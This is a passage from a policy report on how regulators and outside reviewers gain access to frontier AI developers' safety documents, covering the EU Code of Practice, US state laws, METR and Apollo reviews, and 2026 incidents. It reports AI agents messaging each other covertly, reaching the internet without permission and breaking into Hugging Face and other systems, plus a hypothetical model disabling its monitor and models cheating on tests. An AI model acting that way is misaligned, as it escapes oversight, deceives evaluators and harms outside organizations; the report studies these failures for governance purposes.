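The Commission may also disclose confidential information from a case if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first give the owner a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission has to issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week. This power might allow it to warn the public about a serious flaw, but two weeks would be a long time if people were already exploiting the flaw.

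The Commission, like the IRS, can use a confidential document against the company that wrote it. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. There is no similar assurance for Model Reports, so a developer that describes a weakness in detail may be giving the AI Office evidence for a case against it.

### What "increased trust" is worth

In return for this openness, the European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that signatories will "benefit from increased trust". It says it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and that they will have less paperwork and more predictable supervision. A joint taskforce chaired by the AI Office also lets signatories discuss how to apply the Code.

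In the first year, the AI Office would also assume good faith if a signatory had not yet carried out all its commitments, and would help it comply without accusing it of breaking the law. The Commission gave up little by this, since it could not fine anyone until August 2026, but the concession probably reassured companies that feared later penalties for early mistakes.

Developers that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties but must find their own way to prove compliance. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says this may take more time and effort. The Commission has also announced stricter checks for these developers, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

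This resembles cooperative compliance in some ways. The framework shows the regulator how the company manages its risks, much as a tax control framework does, and companies that are open with the regulator can expect lighter supervision. Some evidence suggests that the AI Office works this way. Virkkunen said that some developers received no safety request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

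But signatories do not get the early certainty that made disclosure worthwhile for companies in the Dutch and American tax schemes. The AI Office has not promised to respond to Model Reports, so a developer can submit a complete report, hear nothing, and still face an investigation a year later. The same law firm describes signing as giving a "presumption of compliance", but this overstates the protection, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

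The Commission's trust in signatories is also based on less evidence than the Stevens committee wanted from Dutch companies. The Commission says it trusts them because they are open about their measures, but openness alone does not show that the measures work. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as claims about test results and computing power.

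This is a fair criticism of current practice, but less so of the rules. Random samples and outside evaluators' reports are real evidence, and Article 92 allows the Commission to check almost anything else. The AI Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts to help it. It is not yet clear how often the Office will use them before something has gone wrong.

The safety chapter has no procedure for removing a signatory, even one that leaves a bad test result out of its Model Report. The IRS, by contrast, can remove a company from CAP for a similar omission. If the AI Office discovered the omission, it could refuse to let the company delay future reports, since delays depend on good faith, and could begin demanding documents under Article 91. The Commission could also reopen a case it had closed on the basis of misleading information. These sanctions are stronger than removal from CAP because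 the company cannot escape them by leaving the Code.

The AI Office formally demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both had signed the Code of Practice and reported their incidents. This is how the arrangement should work after such serious failures, but it means other developers cannot expect signing or voluntary disclosure to spare them a formal request.

### Who signed and who refused

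Most frontier developers signed the code. The 26 early signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. They may have signed despite disliking some commitments, because the alternative was to face the same law without an agreed way of satisfying it.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that it supports AI safety. It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Its partial signature makes little difference to the AI Office's access to safety documents, because the chapter it signed is the one that requires Model Reports.

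Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and the company argued that the Code would restrict innovation. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the AI Office can demand much of the same information under Article 91. But because Meta has not promised to send a Model Report when it releases a model, the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

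## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American developers also face binding rules at home, written by states rather than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 applies in stages from 2027. All three laws require large developers to publish information about their models and to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. None gives that office a right to the full assessments behind the summaries.

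The three laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded human control. Developers can leave smaller risks out of their reports.

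### What California requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

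California's law also requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, which is probably the law's most useful requirement. Companies could previously break their safety policies without penalty, but California can now seek a fine. However, each company still writes its own policy, and a vague policy is hard to violate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

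The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this is enough. The transparency report contains much less than the EU's Model Report, which can also arrive on the day of release.

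California's SB 53 lets developers redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could ask for the full text later, but the law itself gives no official a right to see it.

In California, a large developer must privately send the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule".

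Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as stolen model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This definition is narrow enough that a developer may not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

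### How a summary differs from an assessment

Suppose a developer runs 200 trials to see whether an internal model will switch off the software that monitors it. The model does so in six. Staff blame a faulty test for four of these and conclude that the risk is low, although one employee objects. The full assessment contains the six cases, the reasons for discounting four of them, and the objection. In the summary, the developer could state only that it tested for interference with monitoring and found a low risk.

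An official with the assessment could ask for the logs of the four discounted trials, which an official with only the summary would not know existed. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer in the example may sincerely believe its conclusion, and the office would need the assessment to judge whether it was reasonable.

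The summaries also depend on how often a developer decides to assess its models. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" but sets no minimum number of assessments. If a developer's framework calls for assessing internal use once a year, the developer may have nothing to summarize in the other three quarters.

The office can do little with a summary. It must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law requires it to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. It may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list of documents it may share doesn't include the summaries. It cannot demand the underlying assessment or delay a release.

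Only California's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation of these rules. That is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3%. Smaller developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them. If the summaries stay with the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General may never see one that would justify a case. His October subpoena to OpenAI shows that he can demand documents in an investigation, but he needs a reason to start one.

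An employee could give the Attorney General that reason. A developer cannot lawfully punish staff who work on these risks for reporting concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The employee who objected in the example might be protected, but a disagreement over four test results may not be enough.

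### What the public can learn about the first year

The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers have published since January 2026, but not the incident reports and summaries of internal risks sent to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts those documents from the state's public-records law because their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

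From 1 January 2027, the office must report every year to the legislature and the governor. The report will contain only anonymized totals and similar information about incidents. The law does not require the office to say how many summaries it received, whether they came on time or whether they were useful. There are good reasons to keep the summaries secret, but publishing the number of late or missing ones would reveal nothing dangerous and would show whether developers are obeying the law.

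### New York's revised RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, which brought the law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

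New York gave up an important access power when it amended the RAISE Act. Under the original Act, the Attorney General could have seen a developer's full safety protocol, while the public would have received a redacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended Act gives no official that right. Accounts differ on whether the amendments also removed an independent audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual audit among the requirements of the Act that Hochul signed in December, while MultiState reports that lawmakers had already removed it. The amended Act doesn't require an audit.

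New York's law is still stronger than SB 53 in some ways. The amending bill, as printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), sends the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a developer needs the office's agreement to send them less often than every three months. The office may pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue developers.

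The office can also write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. The bill mentions the possibility of requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. The office might also try to require full assessments, though a developer could object that the legislature asked only for summaries. This rulemaking power gives a regulator the best chance under any of the three laws to get the documents themselves. The department already supervises cybersecurity at financial companies, so it should be better prepared than an emergency office to handle confidential technical records. Developers will pay the new office's costs, which should help it hire specialists.

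New York also protects the summaries from public-records requests, but the exemption in the January bill mistakenly cites section 1421 as the source of the summary requirement, instead of section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. The bill has no whistleblower section like California's.

### Illinois and the independent audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries.

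Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid notes or copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

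The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The Dutch tax authority needed this kind of evidence about internal controls and often lacked it. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, but need not decide whether a particular model is safe.

State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If either asks to see the report, the developer can withhold trade secrets and anything that might harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

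The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), an earlier draft filed on 11 May, would have let both bodies read the report on request, with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". It would also have started audits in 2027 and required auditors to list every instance of noncompliance they identified, not only material deviations. The final law has better rules on auditors' independence and competence but leaves out the broader access.

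The final text does not explain the change, though its list of permitted redactions suggests that legislators took into account developers' worries about trade secrets and security. It also exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public-records requests, even though it gives the state no right to obtain them. The exemption could matter if the Attorney General obtained an unredacted report in an investigation.

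An annual audit will often come too late to affect a release. If a developer releases a model on 1 February 2028 and receives its audit report on 1 December, the state may not get its redacted copy until 31 December, eleven months after the release. The audit could still lead the developer to correct a poor procedure before its next model.

The main differences between the three laws are:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
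|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who can change the three-month schedule for summaries | Developer alone | Developer, if the state agrees | Developer, if the state agrees |
| Law expressly allows the recipient to pass summaries on | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
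| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Trust without much verification

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024. A group of experts then advised the state on frontier AI and recommended the principle of "trust but verify" in a 2025 report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopted key elements of the report. The law relies mostly on trust, since a large developer must say how far outside evaluators were involved but does not have to involve any.

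In September 2026 California added some verification, but it is voluntary. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations to assess AI models. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it puts one of the experts' main recommendations into law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These laws may help a developer find a credible reviewer, but under SB 813 the developer still decides whether to let one read its internal documents.

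According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois largely followed it. Common rules help developers, who can prepare one framework and one set of summaries for all three states, but the states could have had common rules and still let officials see full documents. California had already rejected a stricter bill, so copying its law probably looked like the safest way to get a bill signed.

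There are also reasons to keep full assessments out of state offices. A leak could help attackers, and an emergency agency may have nobody who can judge a test of a model's hacking skills. Both problems can be addressed without limiting officials to summaries. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site without taking notes, and the state's own experts could read it under the same conditions.

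### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to limit states' power to regulate AI. States that did not comply risked losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, and Illinois and California passed their new laws the following year. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed binding rules for frontier developers that could replace the state laws.

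California and New York can let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's if it is at least as strict, but New York would still receive copies of the reports. In Illinois, a developer could satisfy the whole law by following suitable federal rules, but only if those rules also required comparable independent audits.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreements count as such contracts and one forbids a developer from sharing certain test results, the developer could omit those results from what it sends to California.

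## Outside reviewers who read the documents

Illinois will require large developers to give an auditor access to their files from 2028, but a few developers already let outsiders read confidential safety documents by agreement. The reviewer signs a nondisclosure agreement, reads the documents, questions the staff who wrote them, and publishes an opinion that omits the confidential material it is based on. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to account for its decisions in public, but that some of the evidence would help attackers or is commercially sensitive.

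A developer may prefer an outside reviewer to a government office because the reviewer cannot fine it. Everyone else has to trust the reviewer's judgement without being able to check it, so the terms of the review matter a lot.

### METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, has done several of these reviews. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR. The next covered the Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic considered eight ways the model might contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on its own, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

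According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report on 11 February 2026, after releasing the model. This version contained five passages missing from the public one. Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal review of the report, and its staff answered more than two dozen questions, partly in a shared chat channel. METR does not list raw test logs or the record of the release decision among the materials it received.

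The five redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought that publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat and that the public would learn little, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage.

Anthropic's answers to METR's questions were more useful. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which reassured METR. Anthropic also admitted that there were methodological problems with its test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried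 about undetected problems in the other experiments. An official who received the unredacted report but could not question anyone would not have learned about either problem.

METR had two main objections. Anthropic had tested whether the model pursued goals its developers did not intend, but had not analysed in depth whether the model behaved better when it recognized a test. METR knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. In its own tests, it had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in five, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide bad intentions from the tests.

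METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised its report by 3 March. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. On 12 March, it published reviews of both versions of the report. METR recommends reading the review of the original, so readers can see what Anthropic changed in response to criticism (METR, 2026).

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but didn't, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential details of the model's training. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable.

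Timing is a bigger problem for a regulator, because METR's confidence depended partly on evidence that isn't available before release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next review shows how much a published summary can leave out. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none believed it could.

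For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a confidential supplement that included the questions from its staff survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 respondents could have put the chance at 40%, and Anthropic would still have counted none of them as believers. METR also thought that the survey's title and wording might have led staff towards reassuring answers.

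Five of the 16 had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Four then gave the reassuring answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly, so "none" was inaccurate. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted that the risk was very low because it had run its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a key field of research. A regulator deciding before release would have had the weak survey and perhaps METR's tests.

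### AVERI's test at Google DeepMind

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. That summer, AVERI tested a model at Google DeepMind but did not review internal safety documents. An outside tester normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them and train the next model to answer them. Developers could prevent this by giving the tester the model's weights, but they almost never do.

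MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how the pilot kept each side's secrets from the other. Both sides first approved the software for the test. Google's weights and AVERI's questions then went, encrypted, into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The hardware issued a cryptographic proof that the enclave was running the approved software. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions, using the same software, PySyft.

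AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services issued and checked the proof. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense comes from legal agreements and code review.

Google DeepMind (2026) presented the pilot as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in its family, which had been on general release for more than a year. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but learned nothing about the model's safety. The method could still help regulators, who could in principle use a similar enclave to search a developer's test logs for specific events without taking a copy of the logs.

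### Four levels of assurance

METR and AVERI both produced "independent assessments", but a reader can rely on them for very different things. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences plain:

- AAL-1: auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. This is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI.
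- AAL-2: auditors see more non-public information, take less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3: auditors assume still less and check more of the company's systems and procedures for themselves. This is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4: auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important. This is not feasible yet either.

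Auditors need more information at higher levels. This information includes models' inner workings, training processes, computing power use, governance records and staff interviews.

The invented developer's model switched off its monitoring software in six of 200 trials. An AAL-1 auditor might read the full assessment and ask why staff discounted four of the six. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the logs and interview the employee who objected. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the developer had not run another 200 trials and deleted the records.

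Most outside assessments fall short even of AAL-1, since they use only public information and public products. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers grant more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms few outsiders see. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, which would gain from a larger auditing industry, but METR's account of its own contract supports these findings. METR's spring reviews probably belong at AAL-1, because METR depended on Anthropic's summaries and answers for much of what it knew.

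Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. METR's second review, for example, did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when METR finished.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It wanted "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access.

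In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise on 12 September. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and CNBC noted that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

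Anthropic acted first. By 15 October six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

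OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The whole pilot therefore cannot finish before mid-March 2027, though the first of its two reports may appear sooner. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

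Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

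Employees may be reluctant to speak anyway. OpenAI dismissed three of them in the autumn, and two, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, an employee with doubts about a release now has a reason not to share them with Apollo.

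### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will also be an embedded evaluator. The two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar doubt. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair.

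Nonprofits can avoid some of this. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. It took no payment for the Google test. But donors may lose interest, and $71 million would not last long if every frontier developer needed a year-round team like the one at Anthropic. Brundage has suggested a common fund that the industry pays into, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

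The second half of that rule matters more, because a developer that chooses its reviewer can avoid a strict one without paying anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI choose theirs. They have a good reason, since they are letting outsiders near some of the industry's most valuable secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A regulator could address this concern by approving a list of reviewers with adequate security and assigning one to each developer. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop around for lenient terms, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

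Developers also choose which questions reviewers examine. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Apollo has proposed that outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data, and what the developer did about each warning sign, according to MINT Research. The autumn agreements at OpenAI cover part of this proposal. But Apollo's access extends only to agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

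### What a reviewer may publish

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then gave up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish, according to CNA.

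At OpenAI, Apollo can publish its conclusions, but the company can remove some of the evidence for them. Apollo can report what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that her team dropped a test after an alarming result, and Apollo could neither get OpenAI to confirm this nor establish it independently, Apollo could still say that the company declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

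The rules for assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "responsible disclosure periods" and a procedure for resolving disputes. Any delay before publication need not apply to a regulator.

### What a regulator would need

Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the most important fact about those inspectors, which is that they work for the regulator. METR's two spring reviews mention no duty to tell any public authority anything, and press accounts of the autumn agreements mention none either. If METR found a serious danger at Anthropic tomorrow, it could publish a warning with some details removed, but a regulator might have to read about it with everyone else. (In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice must include any available reports by outside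 evaluators in their Model Reports. That duty falls on the developer, and the documents can arrive on the day of release.)

A law could change this by entitling the regulator to the report without the developer's redactions, and by requiring the reviewer to report serious dangers at once. Brundage and colleagues envisage sharing unredacted reports with regulators in some cases. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The regulator should also be able to add its own questions. In METR's case, an official might have asked for the record of the release decision.

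The review would also have to start much earlier. METR's first review of Opus 4.6 took three weeks and its second took just over seven, counting only the time until it sent Anthropic the finished text. For a release on 1 June 2027, a reviewer who needed seven and a half weeks would have to receive the documents by about 10 April. If the regulator then wanted 30 days to read the review, the reviewer would need the documents by about 11 March. The developer might still be training the model then, so the reviewer would have to follow the work as it happened, as METR can now do at Anthropic, and update the findings before release. A review of risks from internal deployment would have to begin even earlier.

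Developers could become less candid with reviewers who owe a duty to the regulator, just as they could with the government testing institutes if those gained the power to punish. Financial auditing suggests an answer. In the Arthur Young case, the Supreme Court reasoned that companies stay open with their auditors, even if the IRS can read the files, because they need a clean opinion on their accounts. AI developers do not yet need a clean opinion from anyone. If they needed one to release a model or use it widely inside the company, a reviewer who was refused a document could withhold the opinion.

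## What authorities learned of the 2026 agent incidents, and when

In 2026, agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. The main incidents happened before Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, so authorities depended on what the companies noticed and chose to report. The known dates are:

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to an authority | Publication |
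|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | European Commission, by 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September | Late September |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | Probably late July | European Commission, by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May | – | European Commission, date unclear | September |
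| Google | May | – | – | September |

### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before 20 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to work alone began leaving one another messages on 12 May, and some of them accessed the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed both in late May.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' message board. The employees on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the affected service. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Testing resumed, and the agents were back online by 8 July. Three days later they were running their own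 commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an alert on 19 July led staff to OpenAI agents that were attacking the company's own internal systems. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face to confirm that these agents were responsible for the attack there, and the two companies compared their findings. California's complaint gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face rather than from its own alert.

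In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called the more capable of the two models a "pre-release" model. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) corrected this, explaining that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The correction matters legally because the EU's rules may not cover a model that never reaches the market. If OpenAI had also described the model to the European Commission as "pre-release", the Commission would at first have misunderstood which rules applied.

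### Authorities with and without a reporting channel

On 23 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the attack, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, as Anthropic did later that month, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's deadline was 25 July, which it met if its notice counted as a formal report.

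California also had a reporting channel, under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition of a critical incident, but neither had taken effect.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the attack may not have qualified for mandatory reporting. It injured nobody, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

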